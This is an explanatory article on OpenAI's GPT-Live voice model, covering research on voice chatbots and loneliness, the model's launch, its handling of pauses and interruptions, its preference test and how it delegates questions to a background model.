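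The March 2025 results seemed to favour voice. For the same amount of use, people in the voice groups reported less loneliness, less dependence and less problematic use than people who typed. Heavy users of the neutral voice, however, had less contact with other people and more problematic use than heavy users of text. People who began with high dependence or problematic use improved more with the engaging voice than with text.

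The revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), no longer supports these differences. It detected no significant effects of mode or topic on the outcomes. The trial therefore doesn't show that voice reduces or increases loneliness or dependence compared with text.

The earlier comparison was hard to interpret because it adjusted for how long people used ChatGPT, which they chose after the researchers assigned them a mode. If an engaging voice makes people talk longer, this adjustment removes part of its effect. It also means comparing heavy users of voice with heavy users of text, who may differ in other ways. Among the heaviest tenth of users, the most common assignment was the engaging voice with free choice of topic, so the assigned condition may well have affected how much people used ChatGPT.

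The trial could also have missed a small effect. With about 327 people in each mode, a simple comparison between two modes has roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of 0.22 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Adjusting for people's starting scores improves those odds somewhat.

On ChatGPT, where people chose their mode, signs of emotion were much more common in voice than in text. In the trial, which assigned modes at random, the chatbot's own messages showed such signs more often in text than in either voice. The engaging voice showed more of them than the neutral one, but users didn't respond with more emotion. This suggests that much of the gap on ChatGPT came from who chose voice and what they wanted to talk about.

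### What heavy use does and doesn't show

The clearest pattern in the trial was that heavier use went with worse outcomes. Most participants used the chatbot for little more than five minutes a day, or 140 minutes in total. The heaviest users ended the month with significantly less social contact, more emotional dependence and more problematic use. In the revised analysis, people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes in every condition. People who trusted the chatbot more or found it more socially attractive also tended to be more dependent on it.

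But nobody was randomly assigned to heavy use. ChatGPT may have replaced contact with other people, or people with fewer social contacts may have used it more. According to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Fang warned against concluding that more use necessarily causes harm.

Participants were, on average, less lonely at the end of the month and socialised less, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so it's impossible to tell whether ChatGPT caused either change.

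The analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, or 39 percent, because many dropped out or broke the study's rules. The researchers excluded 644 for missing daily tasks, 535 for missing the first or last survey, and 29 for typing when they should have used voice. If the people who left reacted differently from those who stayed, the results could be misleading. Those who stayed received $100 for finishing, and nearly 70 percent of them had never used ChatGPT's voice before, so they were quite unlike people who choose to talk to it for hours. The trial also used a turn-based voice, so it didn't test how people respond to a full-duplex one.

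### A shift in whom people turn to

The same trial did find an effect on people's preferences. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report whether participants would choose an AI, a human or both for discussing personal issues. Over the month, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent. Both changes were small, at 0.12 standard deviations. They depended on what people had talked about:

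| Assigned topic | Chose AI, before | Chose AI, after | Chose a human, before | Chose a human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

After adjusting for earlier preferences, the odds of choosing AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group, and 2.25 times as high in the free-choice group, as in the non-personal group. This is better evidence of cause than the link with heavy use, because the researchers assigned the topics at random. However, the groups' starting figures of 31.6 and 20.2 percent differed by more than chance would usually produce in groups this size, so uneven dropout may have affected the comparison. The researchers also measured whom people said they would prefer, not whom they actually turned to.

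This kind of shift also happens in text conversations. In two other experiments by Shi and colleagues, people spent five minutes typing about an emotional experience to either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of those who typed to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who typed to a person.

People can also form much stronger attachments to a chatbot's personality. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines the protest by users who wanted OpenAI to keep GPT-4o. Some described its removal as losing a friend, and they were attached to the model's character rather than a particular voice.

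### Later studies of loneliness

Evidence on voice assistants for older people is more hopeful but weaker. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older adults living alone, in which frequent use of an AI smart speaker was associated with less loneliness two months later. In a 12-week study of 50 people, loneliness fell significantly among those who followed an enhanced routine with a voice assistant, but the comparison group also used a voice assistant.

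*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three randomised trials with 190 participants. It estimated a reduction in loneliness of 0.67 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23, so it is unclear from these trials whether such systems help or harm. The review covered robots as well as conversational software.

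Longer studies of chatbots in general point to a risk in using them for companionship. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study in four English-speaking countries. Lonely people were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and doing so may have made them lonelier over time. If so, the link runs in both directions, which makes the correlation with heavy use even harder to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained companionship with chatbots on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower wellbeing. Only 439 of its 1,182 participants answered the second survey, about a year later.

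Unlike the OpenAI and MIT trial, a trial from November 2026 had some people stop using AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also met more people in person. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. These effects are small, and some of the difference could come from dropout, since 86 percent of the two-week group completed the main study's final survey, compared with 74 percent of the one-day group.

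The trial didn't examine voice separately, and 84.4 percent of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Some who gave it up said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help instead, which suggests a chatbot can displace human contact even when people don't use it for company. But people who had used AI for more time each day didn't benefit more from stopping, though one would expect them to if heavy use itself were making them lonely. People with older ChatGPT accounts did benefit more.

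## What OpenAI released on July 8, 2026

The first signs of a full-duplex replacement for ChatGPT's older voice modes appeared in June 2026, about three weeks before OpenAI announced it.

### GPT-Bidi-1

On June 16, X user M1Astra reported that OpenAI was preparing a voice model called GPT-Bidi-1, with a "major leap in intelligence". "Bidi" is short for "bidirectional", meaning sound passes in both directions at once. TestingCatalog (2026), a website that tracks unreleased AI features, found traces of the model in the web and mobile versions of ChatGPT and warned that the name might change.

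A week later, on June 23, TestingCatalog reported that some users already had the model in the app. Android Authority reported the same. Both expected an official release that week, but it came about two weeks later. Willison (2026) also had preview access in the iPhone app for a few weeks before the launch.

Some users saw GPT-Bidi-1 in a menu next to Advanced Voice Mode, according to Open Magazine's *ChatGPT’s New Audio Model Is About to Listen and Talk*. The app had three levels for it, Instant, Medium and High, but nobody outside OpenAI knew whether these were different model sizes, speeds or something else. OpenAI didn't use the name GPT-Bidi-1 when it announced GPT-Live. But GPT-Live had the same three levels and could also listen while speaking, so GPT-Bidi-1 was almost certainly an early version of it.

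### Versions and plans

GPT-Live began to appear in ChatGPT's iPhone and Android apps and on its website on Wednesday, July 8. Thurrott (2026) expected all free and paid users to have it within a few days. OpenAI released two versions, and the plan decided which one a person got:

| | GPT-Live-1 | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | Go, Plus and Pro | Free |
| Extra charge | None | None |
| Reasoning settings | Instant, Medium or High | No choice |
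| Background model | GPT-5.5 Instant on the Instant setting, GPT-5.5 Thinking on Medium and High | GPT-5.5 Instant |

GPT-5.5 Instant answers quickly, while GPT-5.5 Thinking works through a problem first. The setting matters only when GPT-Live delegates a question. A Plus subscriber who chose Instant had the same background model as a free user but a different voice model.

Until OpenAI changed the limits in September, Plus and Pro subscribers who reached their Voice limit dropped from the larger voice model to the mini version.

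GPT-5.5 was about to be replaced as OpenAI's best public model. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-Live voice model series ahead of broad GPT-5.6 release*, dates GPT-5.5 to April, and OpenAI had scheduled the public release of GPT-5.6 for the day after GPT-Live's. OpenAI promised to keep updating the background model as new ones came out. It announced GPT-5.6 for Voice on September 9, two months after the text model's planned release. That delay was short compared with the lag in Advanced Voice Mode, whose knowledge was about two years old by the end.

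Organisations had to wait longer than free users. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the launch did not include Business, Enterprise or Edu workspaces. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026), a separate changelog, dates the Business release to July 23, with one hour included and each further minute charged at five credits.

### What people could do with it

The new ChatGPT Voice works inside an ordinary chat. The reply appears as text while GPT-Live speaks it, and the user can type a message or add an image without leaving the conversation. GPT-Live can also search the web and use ChatGPT's memory, which holds details from earlier chats.

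For topics such as weather, stocks and sports, the app shows a visual card while the conversation continues. This helps when an answer would be tedious to hear and hard to remember, such as a week's temperatures.

Live translation was also new. Deutscher points out that ChatGPT's earlier voice mode could not translate in real time because it had to wait for the speaker to finish.

OpenAI "remastered" ChatGPT's nine existing voices for GPT-Live but did not explain what that involved. The voices are Arbor, Breeze, Cove, Ember, Juniper, Maple, Sol, Spruce and Vale. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Voice*, briefly describes each one, such as "Composed and direct" for Cove and "Cheerful and candid" for Maple. Sky, which OpenAI withdrew in 2024, did not return. GPT-Live uses only predefined voices, and OpenAI added safeguards to stop it from imitating real people.

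People most likely couldn't upload files to GPT-Live until August 7, when OpenAI announced file uploads as a new feature. In its July 8 release notes, the company mentioned only text and images. Its launch post that day included file uploads among the things that Voice "continues to support", but it may have been describing ChatGPT Voice as a whole, including the older modes. The August update also let people use GPT-Live in Projects, ChatGPT's folders for related chats and files.

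### What was missing

GPT-Live did not support live video or screen sharing. Eligible subscribers could still share video in Advanced Voice Mode, but they had to give up full-duplex conversation to do so. OpenAI said it hoped to add both features to GPT-Live soon, but neither was available by November.

ChatGPT Voice also lacked plugins and connected apps, as Thurrott noted. These let ChatGPT work with other services, such as a user's email or calendar, and OpenAI didn't add them to Voice until September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the voice models also couldn't run code and had few tools of their own. They depended on the background model for most work beyond conversation.

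OpenAI tuned GPT-Live for some of ChatGPT's most popular languages but didn't say which. It warned that the model might have a non-native accent or gaps in its fluency in some other languages. An accent matters most to people who use ChatGPT to practise a language, one of the uses OpenAI advertised.

Outside developers couldn't build on GPT-Live at launch. OpenAI planned to add it to the API and offered a form for developers who wanted to be notified. Until then, they could use GPT-Realtime-2, a voice model OpenAI had released to developers in May.

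### How many people use voice

OpenAI's figure of more than 150 million people a week covers "features like Voice and Dictation". With Dictation, ChatGPT turns a recorded message into text that the person can edit before sending, so someone can use it every day without ever hearing ChatGPT speak.

Dictation runs on a separate speech-to-text model, which OpenAI had updated on June 26. OpenAI didn't break down the 150 million total, so the number of people who hold spoken conversations could be anywhere below that. The figure dates from the launch, so it counts users of the older systems and can't measure GPT-Live's popularity.

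### Why OpenAI could offer it for free

Axios explains that voice usually costs more to provide than text because it uses more tokens, as Moshi does. A full-duplex model also has to process audio for the whole call, even while the user is thinking.

OpenAI said it could include free users from the first day because the cost of running its models had fallen enough to make voice affordable. It published no figures to support this. Free users got the smaller voice model and could not choose the slower reasoning settings, which presumably saved money too.

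### What happens to the recordings

OpenAI keeps audio from GPT-Live conversations for 30 days. Axios reported at launch that the company stores the audio for context and memory, and that users can delete or export their data at any time. The clips are alongside the transcript in the user's chat history.

After a user deletes a chat, OpenAI can take up to 30 days to delete its audio, and it may keep the audio longer for security, safety or legal reasons. The same rule applies to Advanced Voice Mode. Standard Voice Mode uses audio only to produce a transcript, so OpenAI deletes the audio once it has been transcribed, unless the user has agreed to share it for training.

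Axios also reported that OpenAI would train its models on voice conversations only if the user opted in. As of November, OpenAI applies that rule to the recordings but not to the words. ChatGPT has two relevant settings:

- **"Improve the model for everyone":** If this is on, OpenAI may train on transcripts and other files from voice conversations, depending on the user's plan.
- **"Include your audio recordings":** OpenAI trains on the sound itself only if the user turns this on as well, or chooses to share a clip in some other way.

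A user who has never agreed to share audio may therefore still be contributing transcripts of everything they said. OpenAI may have changed the policy between July and November, or it may have been talking only about audio at the launch.

OpenAI staff may listen to audio clips that users share, for example to find out where ChatGPT misheard someone. The company takes steps to reduce the personal information in clips before training on them. It also separates some clips from the account they came from, and it can keep using those clips after the user stops sharing. OpenAI built some of GPT-Live's safety tests using recordings from people who had opted in.

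### What OpenAI did not disclose

OpenAI published much less about GPT-Live than Kyutai did about Moshi. According to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI did not disclose the model's parameter count, architecture details, training data, knowledge cutoff, latency measurements or usage-based pricing at launch.

OpenAI published no latency figures for GPT-Live, which is surprising because speed was one of its main selling points. OpenAI had given an average response time for GPT-4o, but it described GPT-Live's speed only in words such as "fast" and left measurement to outsiders such as Agora.

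The knowledge cutoff matters because GPT-Live answers some questions without delegating them to the background model. The background model can make up for old knowledge, but only if the voice model detects that a question should be delegated. Without a published cutoff, users can't tell which of GPT-Live's quick answers might be out of date.

OpenAI described the training data only in broad categories: public information from the internet, material from partners, and data from users, human trainers and researchers. It did not say how many hours of speech the data included or what share of the recordings had each speaker on a separate track.

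In a later engineering post, OpenAI wrote that the voice model controls the conversation and that the system's main job is to keep audio flowing in and out of the model without a break. Reasoning and tools run separately. The post doesn't specify how the model represents sound or how often it decides whether to speak, beyond the "many times per second" in the launch post.

### Voice as a main way to use a computer

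Atty Eleti, who leads the ChatGPT Voice product at OpenAI, told reporters that voice could become "kind of the primary interface to computing". eWeek's *GPT-Live Explained* reports that he also expected people to use it to manage complex tasks that AI agents carry out over long periods. When reporters asked about hardware, OpenAI had nothing to announce.

Eleti said he had talked with ChatGPT for 30 to 40 minutes at a time on walks, and Quartz (2026) describes the new mode as designed for longer conversations. One product lead's habits don't show how long ordinary users will talk, but if many of them talk for that long, the MIT trial's findings on heavy use become more relevant.

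On July 8, GPT-Live was far from being a main interface. People could ask it questions and have it look things up, but it didn't support connected apps or screen sharing, so it couldn't do much with their other apps. OpenAI's agents for longer tasks were in other parts of ChatGPT. These included Codex, a coding tool, and ChatGPT Work, which was introduced on July 9 and produces documents, spreadsheets and websites.

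On July 23, OpenAI brought ChatGPT Voice to both of these in its desktop app. Users could start a task by speaking, ask how it was going and coordinate several agents in one conversation. For Business customers, this cost about six credits per minute, plus the usual charge for the agents' work.

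## How GPT-Live handles pauses, interruptions and silence

In Advanced Voice Mode, the system ended the user's turn after a long enough silence, and the model then replied. According to OpenAI, GPT-Live instead decides "many times per second" whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool.

Most of the time, GPT-Live should continue what it is already doing, either listening while the user talks or talking while the user listens. It can also call a tool, for example to start a web search without stopping the conversation. It can also choose to interrupt, so it may sometimes talk over the user by design.

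Deciding this often lets the model react quickly, but it also creates many chances for mistakes. OpenAI hasn't published the rate, so suppose it is 12.5 decisions per second, as in Moshi. The model then has about 37 chances to start talking during a three-second pause. To stay silent through 95 percent of such pauses, it can have only about a 0.14 percent chance of speaking at each step, since (1 − 0.0014)³⁷ is about 0.95. With the same chance per step, it would interrupt roughly one in six ten-second pauses. Real decisions aren't independent, because the model takes the whole conversation into account, but the example shows why long pauses are hard.

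### Waiting through a pause

Someone who stops after "I'd like to book a table for" clearly has more to say. "I'm not sure" is harder to judge, because it could be a complete answer or the start of a long explanation. The model also has to use sound and context, such as whether the user's voice trails off or whether the user was just asked a difficult question. If the model speaks too early, it answers half a thought, and the user may forget the rest. If it waits too long, a user who has finished may wonder whether the app has frozen.

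Advanced Voice Mode often spoke too early. In *Feature Request*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, users complained that it started talking when they paused for a second or two. Several wanted the hold-to-talk button from Standard Voice Mode, and one suggested letting users choose how long a pause to allow. iClarified's *ChatGPT Voice Mode Now Interrupts You Less* (2025) reports that OpenAI announced an update in March 2025 to reduce these interruptions. But in July 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s ‘smartest voice model ever’ is rolling out to everyone today* still described the old mode as often speaking when a user went quiet to think.

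Moshi and other full-duplex models often mistake a pause for the end of a turn, so *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* goes too far in arguing that full-duplex operation removes the need to guess whether the user has finished. OpenAI acknowledges on its help page, which now covers the October successors to the launch models, that ChatGPT may still interrupt people during long pauses.

OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that in early evaluations by Speak, a company that makes a language tutor, GPT-Live-1 cut interruptions by almost 80 percent compared with earlier turn-based systems. Language tutoring is a demanding use because learners often stop to search for a word. The announcement doesn't give the number of interruptions that remained or how long learners waited for a reply after they had finished. The waiting time matters because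 a turn-based system with a longer silence limit would also interrupt less, but it would reply more slowly.

OpenAI advises developers to describe in GPT-Live's instructions how patient it should be and how it should respond to interruptions. With the turn-based models, developers could set the silence limit in milliseconds.

### Stopping for an interruption

*ChatGPT's voice feature gets another upgrade!* (Rocky, 2026) gives the example of a user who hears half of a travel plan and says, "Wait, make it suitable for kids." GPT-Live should stop and change the plan. If the user says "yeah" or "nice" instead, it should continue. The length of a remark does little to distinguish these cases, since "no" is as short as "yeah". "Oh, I've been there" could be a passing comment or a request to suggest somewhere else.

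If the model keeps talking when the user makes a correction, the user has to listen to an answer they no longer want. The conversation also keeps breaking off if the model stops for every "yeah", and users may learn to listen in silence.

Advanced Voice Mode was already good at stopping when users interrupted it. Vice (2025) describes an OpenAI demonstration from November 2025 in which a user interrupted a list of pastries to ask how to pronounce one, and ChatGPT paused. But Agora's tests showed that Advanced Voice Mode also stopped for other sounds, so GPT-Live mainly needed to get better at talking through them.

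OpenAI's turn-based models for developers show how unwanted stops can happen. According to LangChain's *TurnDetection*, a reference page for programmers, the volume-based detector by default cuts off the reply as soon as it detects speech. In *Gpt-realtime-2 + LiveKit*, Lau asked other developers for help after trying various settings without success, and was told that with this detector, an "ok" from the listener can stop the model at any threshold. Advanced Voice Mode made the same kind of mistake, though it may not have used exactly the same detector.

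GPT-Live handles interruptions without outside software. According to the documentation for Pipecat, a toolkit for building voice applications, developers should therefore disable the toolkit's own interruption handling. GPT-Live also processes both the user's speech and its own. If someone says "that one" just after it names a pastry, the timing can help it work out which pastry they mean.

Hearing someone while talking is still difficult. OpenAI warns that overlapping speech can affect what ChatGPT hears and make the written transcript less accurate.

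### Saying "mhmm"

GPT-Live can say "mhmm", "yeah" or "got it" while the user is talking. To do this well, it has to predict that the user will keep talking, find a moment when a short sound won't interrupt them, and choose a suitable response. "Got it" works after a clear instruction. A "yeah" after a false statement could sound like agreement, and a cheerful "mhmm" would be out of place while someone is describing a death in the family.

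A backchannel that comes too late, or sounds too much like the start of a sentence, can make the user stop and wait for an answer that never comes. Advanced Voice Mode didn't have this problem because it spoke only in its own turns and so couldn't give backchannels. An "mhmm" would have been a reply, and the user would have had to start a new turn to continue.

Too many small noises can also be distracting. In TechRadar's *I spent 20 minutes counting everything I hate about ChatGPT’s new voice*, the journalist Becca Caddy counted more than 100 filler words and conversational noises in about 20 minutes, including long "hmmms" and drawn-out "yeeeahs". Many of these seem to have come in ChatGPT's own replies rather than while she was speaking, so her count doesn't measure how often it gives backchannels.

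### Staying quiet on request

At a press demonstration that TechRadar attended, an OpenAI employee told ChatGPT not to reply until he spoke to it directly. It stayed quiet until he said "Hey Chat", a name he had made up for the occasion.

This differs from waiting through a pause. The model has to keep following the instruction for as long as the user wants to think aloud, without responding to complete sentences or even questions that would normally need an answer. It also has to distinguish someone calling it from someone mentioning it, as in "I asked Chat about this yesterday."

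One user in the *Feature Request* thread, who talked to ChatGPT while driving, had asked Advanced Voice Mode to speak only after he said "over". It agreed but kept interrupting. The model may have understood the request. In OpenAI's turn-based developer models, the detector by default triggers a response whenever the user stops speaking. If Advanced Voice Mode worked the same way, the detector made the model respond after every pause, regardless of what it had agreed to do. GPT-Live can continue to produce silence when the user pauses.

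GPT-Live doesn't always stay silent when asked to. OpenAI recommends making the request at the start of the conversation, for example with "Wait until I ask you to respond", but warns that a long pause or someone else's voice may still trigger a reply. That could be embarrassing if the user has left ChatGPT listening during a meeting. Failing to notice when someone calls it matters less, because the user can call again.

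### Slowing down

A person practising French who says "slow down" probably wants slower speech, while someone following a recipe may want one step at a time. GPT-Live has to infer from the conversation which the user means and how long the change should last.

In Advanced Voice Mode, saying "slow down" during a reply counted as an interruption, so the reply stopped and the pace could change only in the next one. A full-duplex model can in principle slow down without stopping. Engadget's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to* listed this among the new abilities at launch, but OpenAI hasn't published a test of how reliably it works. Users can ask for faster or slower speech but can't set an exact speed.

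Slower speech can also lead users to interrupt the model, because they may think it has finished when it leaves a long gap between phrases. Caddy noticed something similar with Arbor, one of the calmer voices, which sometimes stopped in odd places.

### Ignoring background noise

The sound of a passing lorry is fairly easy to tell from speech, but a television is harder to distinguish from the user because it produces complete sentences, including questions. GPT-Live has to assess whether the voice matches the user's, how close it sounds, and whether the words fit the conversation. Even the user may be speaking to someone else, such as a child in the room.

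Advanced Voice Mode often failed at this, and it could stop for no obvious reason. One person in the forum thread reported that it broke off its replies in a quiet room, even with wired headphones, and that the transcript sometimes contained words he hadn't said. He suspected that it mistook tiny noises for speech.

OpenAI says GPT-Live is better at focusing on the user's voice when there is traffic or conversation nearby. The model responds to the television if it filters out too little sound, but filtering out too much makes it ignore a friend who has joined the conversation or a user who has walked across the room.

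Conversations with several people remain a weak point. OpenAI says it designed Live mode mainly for one person at a time and that ChatGPT may respond when people are talking to each other. For users who have trouble with interruptions, the company suggests headphones, a quieter place or the iPhone's Voice Isolation setting, which filters the sound before ChatGPT receives it.

### Translating while someone speaks

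For live translation, GPT-Live has to listen to one sentence while it says another. It also has to translate what the speaker says instead of responding as it usually would, so if the speaker asks "What time does the train leave?", it should translate the question and not look up the departure time.

The hardest decision in translation is when to start speaking. Languages put words in different orders, so the model can't translate each word as it arrives. English puts the verb before the object, as in "She bought a red bicycle", while Hindi normally puts the verb at the end. When translating that sentence into Hindi, the model can start with "she" but must wait for the bicycle before saying "bought". Waiting for the whole sentence is safer but leaves the listener further behind, while starting early risks a wrong guess that the model can correct only by saying something else aloud.

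Advanced Voice Mode could also translate, but only after the speaker stopped. The Deep View's *Why the latest ChatGPT Voice feels more human* reports that it made an unnatural "thinking" sound while it processed the words, which forced people to break off the conversation. It could also translate a fragment if the speaker paused mid-sentence.

OpenAI demonstrated the new version to journalists before the launch, and their descriptions of its live translation differ slightly. TechRadar compared it to United Nations interpreters, who talk while the speaker is still talking. The Deep View wrote that the model translated into Hindi during the presenter's speech and then "chimed in with the completed Hindi translation", which sounds more like waiting for the end of a passage. Both were impressed. Engadget's later hands-on article, *How to use ChatGPT's new, more natural Voice Mode for conversations*,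 recommends GPT-Live for live translation because it responds quickly. None of the three measured the translations' accuracy or how far they lagged behind the speaker.

### A laugh at the wrong moment

During the pre-launch preview, GPT-Live interrupted Willison to laugh at things he hadn't meant as jokes, which he found rude and condescending. After looking through his transcripts, he suspected the trigger was a series of questions about where owls go before dusk, including "The owls exist, right? Are they hiding in holes?" He reported the problem to OpenAI, which seems to have adjusted the model, and the laughs became less likely.

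GPT-Live mistook a sincere question for a funny one and laughed before Willison had finished talking. Advanced Voice Mode could also laugh and misread a tone of voice, but it had to wait until it judged that he had finished, so the laugh would have come at the start of its reply. GPT-Live is full-duplex, so it can interrupt someone who hasn't paused at all.

The ability that caused the problem also makes backchannels possible. A short laugh during a friend's story shows attention much as "mhmm" does, and the model has to produce both while the other person is speaking. OpenAI could make GPT-Live less likely to produce any sound at such moments, but that would also reduce useful backchannels. Teaching it to recognise jokes better would avoid this trade-off but is harder. OpenAI hasn't said which approach it took.

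A transcript is also a poor record of this kind of error, because the words can all be correct while the timing is wrong. Willison had to work out afterwards which remark had set off the laugh. This is a single report about a preview version, and he still found the model very impressive. His longest conversation with it lasted an hour, while he walked his dog.

### The human preference test

OpenAI had people rate whole conversations with GPT-Live against matched conversations with Advanced Voice Mode, each lasting 5 to 10 minutes. The ratings covered overall preference, turn-taking, interruptions, conversational flow and how natural the interaction felt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time* gives the share of comparisons that each new model won. Rocky also reports the average ratings from OpenAI's charts, which are out of 7 according to eesel AI's *GPT-Live review*.

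| Model | Preferred to Advanced Voice Mode | Flow | Pleasantness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live-1 | 75.7% | 4.96 | 5.19 |
| GPT-Live-1 mini | 69.2% | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Advanced Voice Mode | – | 3.80 | 3.82 |

GPT-Live-1 won about three comparisons for every one it lost, and the mini version won a little more than two.

The preference shares count a slight preference as much as a strong one, so the ratings give a better idea of how much the new models improved. GPT-Live-1 scored 1.16 points higher than Advanced Voice Mode for flow and 1.37 points higher for pleasantness. The mini version scored only 0.53 and 0.65 points higher, less than half the larger model's gains, although it was preferred to the old mode nearly as often. Free users therefore got a clear improvement, but a considerably smaller one than the preference shares suggest.

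OpenAI's launch post doesn't give the number of raters. With only 100 independent comparisons, the margin of error for GPT-Live-1 would be about 8 percentage points either way. Its lead over Advanced Voice Mode would still be convincing, but the 6.5-point gap between the two new models would not. That gap would need around 360 comparisons for each model to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

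The test also can't isolate the effect of better turn-taking. GPT-Live had remastered voices and could get answers from a much newer text model, and raters may have liked those changes too. Ten minutes may be too short for someone to get tired of hearing "mhmm", or to find out how the model handles a long silence on a walk.

*One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* points out that OpenAI compared GPT-Live only with its predecessor, a 2024 voice mode that many users already found frustrating. OpenAI published no comparison with rivals such as Google's Gemini Live, which also offered continuous conversation.

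## How GPT-Live hands search and hard questions to a stronger model

GPT-Live is good at conversation, but it isn't OpenAI's strongest model. In the system card, OpenAI describes both July versions as less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several intelligence tests. GPT-Live hands web searches, hard reasoning and longer tasks to a background model, which was GPT-5.5 at launch.

OpenAI announced this arrangement for ChatGPT in July but didn't explain how it works. The details come from its documentation for developers, who got GPT-Live-1 through the API in September. OpenAI documents the messages and identifiers only for the API, so ChatGPT's internal version may differ.

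### Recognising that it needs help

Suppose someone asks GPT-Live, "Is the science museum open late this Friday?" The model has to detect that it doesn't have this week's opening hours.

In the API, developers give the voice model a short list of what the background model can do and specify when to delegate to it. Under the template in OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live*, the voice model should delegate if a request needs one of the listed abilities or careful reasoning, or if a correction changes work already under way. It shouldn't delegate if the conversation already contains the answer, or if it first needs to ask the user what they mean.

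The voice model delegates by generating a special marker. In *SALMONN-duo*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with using a separate small network that reads the voice model's internal state and decides whether to delegate. Their system pairs a small full-duplex voice model with a stronger text model. Without help from the text model, the voice model trained with a marker correctly answered 68.5 percent of questions from TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, compared with 56.9 percent for the best version with a separate network. The marker apparently interfered less with what the model already knew.

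Once GPT-Live has asked for help, the API sends an event called `session.delegation.created`. It contains an identifier for the task and a timestamp, but not the question. The background model gets the question in one of two ways:

- **Responses delegation:** OpenAI's servers run the background model and supply the conversation to it.
- **Client delegation:** The developer's application keeps a transcript, works out what the user wants and sends the request to any model it likes.

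ChatGPT probably works more like the first, since OpenAI runs both models. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* also describes them as sharing the conversation's context while running separately.

Sharing the conversation helps with requests that make little sense alone. If the user has been discussing the museum and asks "And on Friday?", the background model can look back to see what she means. In Alibaba's voice agent, described in the *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (2026), the background agent doesn't automatically receive the conversation, so the voice model has to write out an objective, which can leave something out. OpenAI's approach avoids that problem, but if the background model reads a transcript, a misheard word can mislead it.

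OpenAI suggests that developers use a prompt to tell the background model that transcripts can contain mistakes, unfinished phrases and later corrections, and that it should ask about unclear details instead of guessing. If the user types something exact, such as an order number, the application should pass on the typed text.

In the API, pictures also go to the background model because the voice model can't accept them. The background model returns a description or answer as text. The same thing probably happens when a ChatGPT user adds a photo to a voice conversation, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

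In a long conversation, GPT-Live may have lost details the user mentioned early on by the time it delegates. OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* gives the default context limit as 128,000 tokens, including audio. Once the conversation passes 90 percent of that limit, the system starts a new copy of the voice engine with the original instructions and at most 8,192 tokens of history, some of it summarized.

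### Talking during the wait

After GPT-Live delegates the museum question, it might say "Let me check." The API requests such an acknowledgment automatically after a delay that developers can set. If the answer is likely to come quickly, an application can cancel the acknowledgment by sending an empty update before the delay ends.

The spoken words and the request are separate, so one can occur without the other. OpenAI warns that a phrase such as "I'm checking that" does not confirm that work has started. If the voice model says this without generating the marker, no work starts and the user is left waiting.

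The template also includes an instruction for GPT-Live not to guess the result while it waits. This matters because the voice model may well have a plausible answer from its training data, such as the museum's hours from two years ago.

Meanwhile, the conversation can continue. The user might ask about something else, or add a detail to the original request.

### Speaking the result

With client delegation, the application returns text to the voice model in one of three kinds of message:

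| Message | What GPT-Live should do with the text |
|---|---|
| `session.commentary.append` | Tell the user, in its own words |
| `session.thinking.append` | Use it in later replies, without speaking it on arrival |
| `session.instructions.append` | Follow it as an instruction, interrupting its own speech if necessary |

For the museum's hours, the application would send the first kind, with the identifier from the original request so that GPT-Live can tell which task the answer belongs to. It could use the second for progress notes, which aren't secret because GPT-Live may repeat them later. According to OpenAI's reference page *Fork WebSocket*, instructions added in the third way also go to the background model in later delegations.

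Each message can hold up to 500 tokens, which is roughly 375 English words or two and a half minutes of speech. That is enough to give opening hours but not a detailed report. With Responses delegation, the result goes back to GPT-Live without the application having to send it.

The API sends a confirmation when the text reaches the voice model, but this doesn't mean the user has heard anything. OpenAI notes that the model may even respond before it has used the whole update. OpenAI therefore recommends that developers check separately whether the task was completed and what audio was played. For example, a restaurant table may be booked even though the caller talked over the spoken confirmation.

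### If the user changes the question

Before the answer arrives, the user says, "Sorry, I meant Saturday." If GPT-Live is speaking, it should stop, but the search continues. In the API, interrupting the voice model doesn't stop the background work. Alibaba's agent works the same way. This makes sense because someone who says "hang on" while crossing a road usually still wants the answer.

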